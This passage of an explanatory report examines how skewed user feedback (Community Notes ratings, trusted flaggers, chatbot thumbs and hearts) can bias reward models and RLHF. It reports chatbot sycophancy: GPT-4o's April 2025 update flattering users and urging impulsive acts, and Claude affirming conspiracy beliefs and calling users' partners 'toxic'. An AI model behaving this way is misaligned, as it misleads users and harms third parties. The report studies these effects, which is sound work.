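|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 90% | 60% | 87% | 0.58 | 0.15 | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.38 | 0.35 | No |

Note A is the most popular, yet X hides it and would do so even if the large camp had 9,000 members. The design's strength is that one side cannot publish a note by turning out in greater numbers. But requiring both sides to agree also gives either side something close to a veto. Notes B and C differ by only 40 ratings out of 1,000, all from the small camp, and that difference determines whether the public sees the note.

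### The most active raters

Roughly 20% of Community Notes raters supplied 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 184 million ratings that about 1.3 million people had given by December 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything, was 0.78. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed close to 0.8 since, so ratings did not become more evenly spread as the programme grew. Note writing is also concentrated, with the top 10% of contributors producing 58% of notes, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

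The most active raters also keep returning to posts by the same authors. The team studied this in the tenth of the ratings that concerned posts by accounts with a known party leaning. As a typical rater gave more ratings, the number of different authors whose posts they had rated levelled off at about 430, compared with about 970 when the team shuffled the authors at random.

The team scored the partisanship of each person with at least 30 of these ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. Supporting a correction of a Democrat's post moved the score towards the Republican end, and vice versa. Raters at every level of activity split into two clusters, but the split was much wider among the most active. On a measure where anything above 2 indicates two distinct groups, the least active tenth scored 2.80 and the most active tenth 4.17. The most active tenth also leaned Republican, although raters as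 a whole leaned slightly Democratic.

These scores probably exaggerate how biased people's judgements are, because they combine which notes people choose to rate with how they rate them. A fair-minded person who rated only notes on Democrats' posts, and approved the accurate ones, would look like a committed Republican. But the choice of notes matters to skew on its own, because an author whose posts raters don't seek out will have fewer corrections rated.

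Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters from the data and reran X's published algorithm. Without the top 10 raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3%) no longer qualified for public display. Another 7,768 notes lost the status "not helpful", which hides a note even from other volunteers unless they click on it. When the team removed the top 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, only 69% of the notes labelled "not helpful" in either the original or the new run had that label in both.

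The simulation's heavy dependence on ten people shows how much influence a few people could have if they chose to misuse it. Nothing suggests that these ten worked together or rated dishonestly. Removing them also removes a great many ratings, so some notes would have changed status no matter who had supplied those ratings.

### Raters who want notes to fail

Truong and colleagues simulated raters because the intentions of real ones can't be observed. They generated ratings by 10,750 simulated people for 20,000 notes, matched the pattern of activity to X's data, and ran the algorithm on the ratings. They had decided in advance which notes were helpful, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

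Even when everyone was honest, the algorithm left many helpful notes unpublished. The share was between 30% and 40% in the mildest conditions and passed 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were. Much of this may come from having too few ratings per note. The realistic data had about 92 per note, and in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters judged every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

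The team then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordination, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Below that level, the filter for unreliable raters caught most of them. But the filter works by checking whether people's ratings agree with the algorithm's decisions, so it no longer detected the saboteurs once there were enough of them to change those decisions.

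Saboteurs who opposed only one viewpoint needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress every helpful note on that side, and the other side's notes were unharmed. If the honest raters were already polarised, or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, saboteurs making up as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they opposed. In such a campaign, the share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%. X could look for a sudden drop like this as a sign of sabotage, although the algorithm places notes on its scale less accurately when under attack.

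Five per cent of X's 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 people, more than most campaigns could recruit. But the simulation scattered its saboteurs among all the raters, while a real group can concentrate on the few notes it cares about. Notes in X's data have about 84 ratings on average, so four people would make up about 5% of the raters on an average note. This is a rough inference, since the simulation did not test small groups focused on a few notes.

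One real case on about that scale appears in Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, which identified five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election to protect posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting. Across 84 posts, notes lost their public status more often than usual. The group did not always succeed, its objections were sometimes correct, and Indicator could not establish who was behind it. Some of the notes might have lost their status anyway, because notes about politicians during an election also divide honest raters.

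Notes can be vetoed without anyone coordinating to block them. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and political data from 13 countries and concluded that requiring raters to agree itself leaves polarising posts with too few corrections.

A company that applied the same rule to flags would face a different trade-off, because the rule would protect people from false complaints but might fail those whose real complaints nobody else shares. E47's reports would have counted for little unless readers who normally disagreed with its members had also objected to the posts. But a slur that only one community recognises as a slur might never get flags from both sides, and the company would then leave it up.

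### When taking part depends on agreeing

Since September 2022, X has also used the statuses its algorithm assigns to notes to decide who may write them. Volunteers gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, and they need enough points to start writing. A writer loses the right to submit more notes if three of their last five are rated "not helpful". The aim was to favour people with a good record, but the rules measure that record by agreement with the algorithm's results.

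Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared raters' behaviour before and after 1 October 2022. They divided raters into a majority and a minority camp by their positions on the algorithm's scale. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The team suspects that these people were guessing what the majority would say, although the drop alone could also mean that they had become less partisan.

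The changes in what volunteers covered support that suspicion. The share of newly annotated posts on controversial topics, such as politics and international conflict, fell by 3.4 percentage points. Raters in the minority camp reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 points relative to other raters. The proportion of annotated posts whose first note ended up "helpful" rose from 6% to 13% on controversial topics and from 6% to 20% on other topics, so volunteers who want to keep a good record have a reason to prefer less controversial posts.

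The timing makes it hard to be sure of the cause. The programme was growing quickly, X had relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. Comparing the two kinds of topic controls for changes that affected both equally, but not for a change that made political notes in particular harder to agree on.

*Auditing the Auditors* proposes giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is consistent, whether or not they side with the majority. In tests on X's data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. The method would remove the reward for conformity, but it could also give more weight to a group of accounts that always votes the same way, since such a group is very consistent. The paper tests the method on past ratings, not against people trying to exploit it.

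### The case for organised flaggers

Many victims need organised help with flagging, although organisation has so far looked like a threat. Someone who finds illegal material about themselves may have to preserve the evidence, work out which law it breaks, find the right form on each platform and chase the reply. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven organisations that do this work. One helps people who have tried everything else. Another helps owners of credible accounts recover those accounts after false reports, so organised flaggers also help defend against mass reporting.

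Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name such an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it shows expertise, independence from platforms, and care and objectivity in its notices. Online platforms must then deal with its notices about illegal content before those of ordinary users. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that these notices get priority because they "are expected to be more accurate". The platform still decides whether to remove anything, and the regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends poor notices.

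An organised minority can work against popularity skew. The French child-protection service e-Enfance (2026) sent platforms 1,946 requests as a trusted flagger in 2025. Of all the reports it received, 16.4% concerned "fisha" accounts, which publish intimate images or private details of girls and women to humiliate them. Most of these victims are presumably unknown outside their own school or town. Few strangers would report on their behalf, and those who did would have trouble identifying the victims.

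About 70 bodies held the status in April 2026. They include the German portal REspect!, child helplines, anti-racism groups, fact-checkers, consumer associations and Ireland's central bank. Roughly a third cover intellectual property, among them anti-piracy companies and representatives of film and music producers. The list covers organisations, not the notices they send, so it doesn't show how much of the priority queue is about copyright.

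Copyright holders have clear legal rights and the money to defend them. That money helps because trusted flagger status brings no funding, and staff at several organisations fit the flagging around their other duties. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that its application had taken six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work by several people. A trade association can charge its members for this work, but people who share a problem and have no office or lawyer cannot easily apply. The platforms' own schemes may favour established names even more. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and that the flaggers in these schemes were often chosen for their reputations.

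There is little evidence on how accurate the notices are, and most of it comes from the flaggers. Point de Contact, a French hotline, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal. INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report* gives an overall removal rate of 97%, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent. If most of the other reports concerned lawful content, the hotline kept many mistaken complaints from reaching platforms.

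A removal rate measures how often platforms acted on notices, which can differ from how often the notices were right. The low figure for intimate images could mean that the hotline makes more mistakes about them, or that platforms and websites are less willing to act. One organisation that reports copyright violations told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had a very high success rate and that such cases are more "black and white" than political content. The German consumer federation vzbv sent just 60 notices in 2025, and many platforms answered slowly, rejected them or did not reply, according to Table.Media's *Trusted Flagger* (2026). vzbv believes those platforms broke the law.

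Public records are also inconclusive. Platforms must enter their moderation decisions in an EU database, but one interviewee, whose organisation had sent dozens of reports, found fewer than ten of them there. Legal scholars whose work Sekwenz and colleagues review have other worries, including excessive removals and governments using public bodies as flaggers to censor speech indirectly.

Even perfectly accurate notices could give a distorted picture of harm. An organisation may report only within its field of expertise, and some rely on the public to tell them where to look. One hotline gets 90% of its reports through an online form. Discarding mistaken reports doesn't help its experts find harms that nobody reported. A company that trained a safety classifier on trusted flaggers' notices would get more accurate examples than from ordinary flags, but they would still mostly cover harms that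 somebody had organised to report.

The priority rule also does not cover private communication. In 2025, e-Enfance made 2,199 requests about content in private messaging services, more than it made as a trusted flagger, and the services handled them under their own procedures. Outside organisations cannot see ordinary chatbot conversations either, so even an expert flagger cannot search them for harm.

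## Who rates chatbot answers, and what do the ratings leave out?

Only the user sees an ordinary chatbot conversation, so a company usually has to rely on that user for opinions of the chatbot's answers. Unlike most of the evidence on flags, the evidence on ratings comes from chatbots, though some of those chatbots are several years old and others had unusual users.

### How many answers get a rating?

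People rarely rate an answer unless the chatbot asks them to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted the ratings in Cider Chat, a chatbot for software developers. Over nine weeks, 372 users had 6,300 conversations and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of them.

Ratings were more common on BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers 227,637 conversations whose users had agreed to share their data, and 19% of these contained at least one rating. The paper classes about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial, so many users may have come to test the chatbot. They may have rated it more readily than someone who wants help with an email would.

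The highest response rate comes from Sounding Board, a chatbot for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. At the end of each conversation, Alexa asked users to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. According to *Sounding Board* (2018), users answered in 43% of conversations that lasted at least three turns.

| Chatbot | Year of data or paper | How users rate | Share of answers rated | Share of conversations with a rating |
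|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding Board | 2017 | Alexa asks for a score | – | 43% |
| BlenderBot 3 | 2022 | Thumbs | 4.8% | 19% |
| Cider Chat | 2025 | Thumbs | 0.6% | 2% |
| Meta AI | 2025 | Hearts | 0.1% | – |

Ratings also cluster within conversations. The BlenderBot figures imply that a conversation with any ratings had about three, so a set of ratings represents fewer people than its size suggests.

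Users left most answers unrated. The BlenderBot team also asked crowdworkers to judge about 6,200 of these, and the crowdworkers found 82.5% of them good. If that sample was typical, about 460,000 of the 2.6 million unrated answers were not good, while only about 60,000 answers got a thumbs-down. Some of those thumbs-downs were probably mistaken. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes the chatbot's launch, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. By these figures, users gave a thumbs-down to roughly one bad answer in ten.

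Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of all answers, usually because the answer made no sense or was off topic. They marked only 0.1% as inappropriate. A company that uses thumbs-down ratings to measure harm will therefore mostly be counting useless answers rather than harmful ones.

Users of newer chatbots may give more praise. BlenderBot received only slightly more thumbs-up than thumbs-down ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 had a thumbs-up. The share rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.7% a year later. The team sampled almost the same number of ratings from each full month, so the data don't show what proportion of Claude's conversations get a rating.

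The rise could come from better answers or from unhappy users leaving. Han and colleagues found that people who gave a larger share of thumbs-down on their first day with Meta AI were less likely to be using it in their second week. If Claude's users behave the same way, more and more of its ratings come from people who like it.

### Who presses the buttons?

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About three-quarters had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and more than half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are far above any measured rate of use for such buttons, probably because the researchers sought people who had given feedback. They advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened paid participants by asking whether they had submitted feedback. People may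 also overestimate how often they rate answers.

Of the respondents, 78% were under 35 and 63% were men. Just over half lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom, and 61% spoke English daily. These figures partly reflect where the researchers advertised and the requirement that paid participants be fluent in English, so they may not describe people who rate chatbots in general.

Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but the association was weak, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had worked with AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, and so were people in some regions. Otherwise, demographic groups gave similar kinds of feedback.

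Heavy users would dominate the ratings even if everyone rated the same share of their conversations. Suppose two people each rate 2% of theirs. One has 100 conversations a month and leaves two ratings a month, while the other has two conversations a month and leaves one rating about every two years.

Of the 78 respondents who hadn't given any feedback in ChatGPT, 27 did not know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied. Only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would be useless. These respondents differ from the social media users who stopped flagging because platforms had ignored them, but the 78 exclude anyone who tried ChatGPT's feedback buttons and then gave up on them.

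Respondents who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development. Social or ethical concerns ranked last among the survey's five motives, which fits how rarely users rated BlenderBot's answers "inappropriate". The users who give the most detailed feedback seem to think of themselves as testers, and are probably more likely to report bugs than social or ethical problems.

Ratings also vary with the subject. Han and colleagues found that hearts are more common when users bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse. A working paper on ChatGPT, quoted by National Review, reports that users give better ratings when they ask for information or advice than when they ask the chatbot to carry out a task.

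The mix of subjects also changes over time. The share of Claude's ratings about software fell during the year, while the share about personal subjects such as relationships and mental health rose. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may have less reason to rate the conversations where those mistakes used to occur, leaving other subjects over-represented. A company could then see more complaints of one kind even though the underlying problem hasn't grown.

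### Is feedback noise, or information that models lack?

Users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down may still tell the chatbot that it got something wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such replies in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots.

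The team labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. They defined feedback broadly, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing details. Little of it was positive, whereas four-fifths of the ratings users give Claude are thumbs-up. The chatbots and users differ, but people may well press a button when they are pleased and type a reply when they are not.

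Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing inappropriate requests.

The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements for answers that users had criticised. It wrote one set from the original question alone and another after also reading the first answer and the user's criticism. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set, separately for each collection. In each of the four resulting comparisons, GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers to two sets of test questions.

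Training on the criticism raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Vicuna's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 with data from WildChat. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, training on the criticism lowered scores in all four comparisons. Mistral's fell the most, from 51.7 to 31.8. The team concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal for training. One explanation they offer is that models trained on it learn to guess what users left unsaid, which doesn't help when a question already gives precise instructions.

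Some of the noise may have come from how they found the feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick it out automatically. When they tested this on the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out were not feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the problem lies in how researchers judge the results. They asked models to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback. In 2,000 tests, a model inserted an error into a good answer, for example by changing a database command that removes inactive accounts into one that removes every account. A model also wrote the feedback, explaining how to fix the error. Another 1,000 tests used real user feedback.

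| Test | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

(For the smaller model's inserted errors, the paper also gives 42.7% and 77.9%.)

The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two versions of each answer without seeing the feedback. They looked only at cases where the version written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so the right choice was clear. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, the judge chose correctly in 54.6% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases with real feedback. It often missed the correction and seemed to favour improvements in style. Judges did worst on problems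 that a model of similar ability could not fix without help, which were also the problems where feedback was most valuable.

This could explain part of the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues also used models to judge answers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-4 scored both sets of test questions and feedback helped on one of them. The two papers also tested different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on criticism of some answers improves its answers to other questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and tested whether criticism helps a model repair the criticised answer. A user's remark that a date is wrong can be very useful for correcting that date without improving the model's answers to other questions.

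The second paper's tests with real feedback are also weaker than its tests with inserted errors. They measured whether the new answer addressed the user's feedback, which is easier for a model that has read it. A human annotator's verdicts agreed only slightly with the automated ones, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also first discarded about half of the real feedback because it reflected an individual user's wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

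In the test most relevant to ratings, the feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong, about as much information as a thumbs-down gives. The share of errors fixed rose by 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 points for the smaller one, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

A company could try to make up for missing ratings by having an AI model judge the unrated conversations. If models overlook some of the problems that users notice, this would work worst for people who rarely give feedback, because they would seldom report the problems the model missed. This is an inference from the second paper, which did not compare groups of users.

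### Harmful conversations with good ratings

Users can also miss problems, and may even reward them. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to check the rated conversations for three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or make personal decisions for them. In some conversations, for example, Claude told people that ordinary coincidences proved they were victims of a conspiracy.

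Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The team found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences in how generously people rate subjects such as relationships and debugging don't fully explain it.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm as well as risk. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had better ratings than average. Ratings were much worse than average when users had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgement in ways that conflicted with their own values. Users in those conversations often expressed regret, while most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only after the user has noticed it.

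The study has important limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95% of their labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe risks of distorting the user's beliefs are also rare, appearing in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily, and a company that trained on users' ratings could make them more common.

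### Harms that a rating cannot carry

Many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe could harm someone other than the user. The users' beliefs that Claude risked distorting were most often about what another person thought or felt, and its moral judgements were most often about people in the user's life. It called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them.

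The partner cannot rate that answer, and the user may be delighted with it. A thumbs-up from a user whose suspicions were just confirmed looks the same as one from a user who got good advice, so an answer that harms the partner can count as a success in the ratings.

Other harms appear only after the user has rated the answer. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. The team reports a pattern of users saying "it wasn't me". A user who gives the draft a thumbs-up before sending it can't know how the other person will react. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT did not let people change their feedback after submitting it, at least in 2023. And someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to that conversation, so the original rating stands.

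People who don't use a chatbot can't rate it, even if someone else uses it to assess their job application or write about their community. ChatGPT's rating buttons appear only after a person has entered a prompt. A minority of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had trouble using ChatGPT or giving feedback, most often because of language or a poor internet connection. The survey probably understates these obstacles because it couldn't include people they had kept from using ChatGPT altogether.

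Ratings might also over-represent harms to famous people if users are better at spotting false claims about them, but this is a guess. None of these studies compared ratings of answers about famous and obscure people, or about well-organised and poorly organised groups.

Anthropic could make that comparison by extending the method of *Who's in Charge?*. It could have a model find conversations in which Claude made a false and damaging claim about a real person, sort them by how well known the person is, and compare how often users gave a thumbs-down. But the model could check a claim about a singer against news reports, while it would have little evidence for checking a claim about a user's former colleague. The test would therefore tend to miss false claims about obscure people, as users may too.

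## What does skewed feedback do to a reward model?

A reward model trained on users' ratings gives most weight to the people who rate most often. If some groups rate more readily than others, its scores will be skewed even when every rating is honest. No one knows how far fame or organisation skews a real chatbot's reward model, so the size of the effect can only be derived using invented numbers. However, OpenAI and Meta have described how real users' ratings affected their chatbots.

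### The score a model learns from thumbs

Suppose a company gives the same answer to many users and trains a reward model on those who rate it, counting a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The model's best prediction is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. Let q be the share of users whom the answer satisfies, r₊ the rate at which satisfied users press thumbs-up, and r₋ the rate at which dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The learned score is then:

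score = q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

If an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users and 1% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up (r₊ = 1%), it gets eight thumbs-up. Its score then depends on who the other 200 users are.

| Dissatisfied users | r₋ | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 3% | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Includes an organised group | 12% | 8 | 24 | 0.25 |
| A quiet group | 0.5% | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

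The answer satisfies the same number of people each time. The organised group can also be small. If its members rate half of the answers they dislike and other dissatisfied users rate 3%, the group needs to make up only 19% of dissatisfied users, or less than 4% of all users, to raise the average rate among dissatisfied users to 12%.

The formula is simpler in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

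score / (1 − score) = q / (1 − q) × r₊ / r₋

The true odds here are 80 to 20, or 4. All of the skew comes from multiplying these odds by the ratio of rates r₊/r₋, which is 1/3 for ordinary users, 1/12 for the organised group and 2 for the quiet group.

A company can't calculate that factor from its ratings. Suppose 0.8% of users press thumbs-up and 0.6% press thumbs-down. The answer may have satisfied 80% of users, with 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users rating it. The same totals would result if it satisfied 20% of users and those rates were 4% and 0.75%.

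Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, encountered this problem when they simulated ratings for a public dataset whose answers GPT-4 had already scored. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction that used outside information about how readily users rate reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Similar corrections without that information still missed by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan believe a company can get this information from the number of thumbs-up and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. That seems optimistic, because the ratio also depends on how many users are dissatisfied.

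The formula changes when a company collects only positive reactions and labels everything else zero, as Meta did with hearts. The learned score is then q·r₊, and dissatisfied users have no separate influence. An answer that satisfies half its users, of whom 0.4% react, scores 0.2%. An answer that satisfies 90% of its users, of whom 0.1% react, scores only 0.09%. (Meta's over-sampling of hearts multiplies every answer's odds by the same number, about 111, so it doesn't change their order.)

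Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) that people often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a chatty reply, however much they like it. Their method separately estimates whether a user liked an answer and whether that user was inclined to react. They prove that the method removes the bias if both estimates are right. Reactions alone can't confirm the estimates, because an answer that 50% of users like and 1% of those react to gets as many reactions as one that 5% like and 10% of those react to. They tested the method on simulated reactions.

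### When skew changes which answer wins

RLHF depends mainly on how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. If everyone who asks about a topic is quick to complain, r₊/r₋ is low for every answer on that topic. Because the skew then depends only on the prompt, it multiplies all the answers' odds by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

For example, suppose answer A satisfies 80% of users and answer B satisfies 70%. If 3% of dissatisfied users rate each answer, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.44. If 12% do, the scores fall to 0.25 and 0.16, but A still scores higher.

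The ranking of two answers can change when the skew depends on what the answer contains. If the organised group objects only to something in A, A scores 0.25 while B stays at 0.44, so B wins although it satisfies fewer people. Any answer that didn't provoke the group would beat A if it satisfied more than half of users. A quiet group has the opposite effect, raising the score of an answer it dislikes. An answer that upsets only people who rate 0.5% of the time can beat A's ordinary score of 0.57 while satisfying just 41% of users.

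In general, the better answer loses when its disadvantage in r₊/r₋ is greater than its advantage in true odds. Here, A's true odds are 1.7 times B's, but the organised group cuts A's r₊/r₋ to a quarter of B's, so A loses.

Popularity skew could enter a reward model by affecting answers to the same prompt differently, depending on their content. Suppose most people who ask a chatbot about a singer are fans, and they give a thumbs-down to an accurate account of a scandal but not to an answer that leaves it out. The reward model would then favour the omission. Even equal rating rates would not help people outside the conversation, such as the hypothetical tenant with the invented fraud conviction, because q measures only users' satisfaction.

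Skew that depends only on the prompt can still cause problems in practice. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trained the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning much about the quality of the answer.

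Companies also sometimes compare scores across prompts. Nie and colleagues wanted to train on difficult prompts and considered choosing those with the lowest average scores. That would have over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold, because long conversations got lower scores whatever their difficulty. They instead chose prompts whose answers varied most in score. The reward model had learned from annotators, but skewed user ratings could cause the same problem.

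### How training magnifies the skew

RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model, which keeps the chatbot from chasing high scores at any cost. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the result of ideal training:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the company uses the logarithm of the learned odds as the reward, the formula becomes:

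new probability ∝ original probability × (true odds)^β × (r₊/r₋)^β

A factor that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, but one that differs between answers remains, and β makes it stronger.

| β | Chance of A, no skew | Chance of A, organised group objects to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 16% |
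| 4 | 90% | 3% |

The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct it, and a stronger penalty also reduces what the model can learn from honest ratings. Skewed ratings do the most harm where the original model gives competing answers about equally often. If the original model gave A 99% of the time, training with β = 1 would still leave A at about 98% despite the skew.

Some training methods use the score itself instead of its log-odds. With these methods, skew that depends only on the prompt keeps the answers in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. In the earlier example, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.13 to 0.09 when dissatisfied users become quicker to rate, so training would favour A less strongly. Other methods, including the one that Han and colleagues used at Meta, depend only on the order, because they generate several answers and train on the one with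 the highest score.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeable answers to keep training from making sycophancy worse. A similar correction for popularity skew would require a company to label which answers harm which groups, and ratings don't contain that information.

### What happened to GPT-4o

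OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case in which user ratings may have made a chatbot worse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined an extra reward signal from this data with changes to memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

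OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

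OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

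If a company trains and tests a model on ratings from the same kinds of users, popularity skew can mislead the training and also make the test results look good. OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests are favourable.

The episode shows ratings rewarding agreeableness, but it does not show popularity skew, because neither account compares ratings from different groups or about different targets. In the formula, flattery raises q because it does please users, whereas popularity skew changes r₊/r₋. If every user rated every answer, flattery would still score well, but differences in rating rates would disappear.

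Human feedback doesn't always teach flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined people's choices between answers in three public datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because choosing between two answers is a different task from giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ordinary use.

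### What Meta learned from hearts and thumbs

Meta's experiments are more informative about the mechanism because the models differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Han and colleagues tested two such models against a baseline.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
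| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

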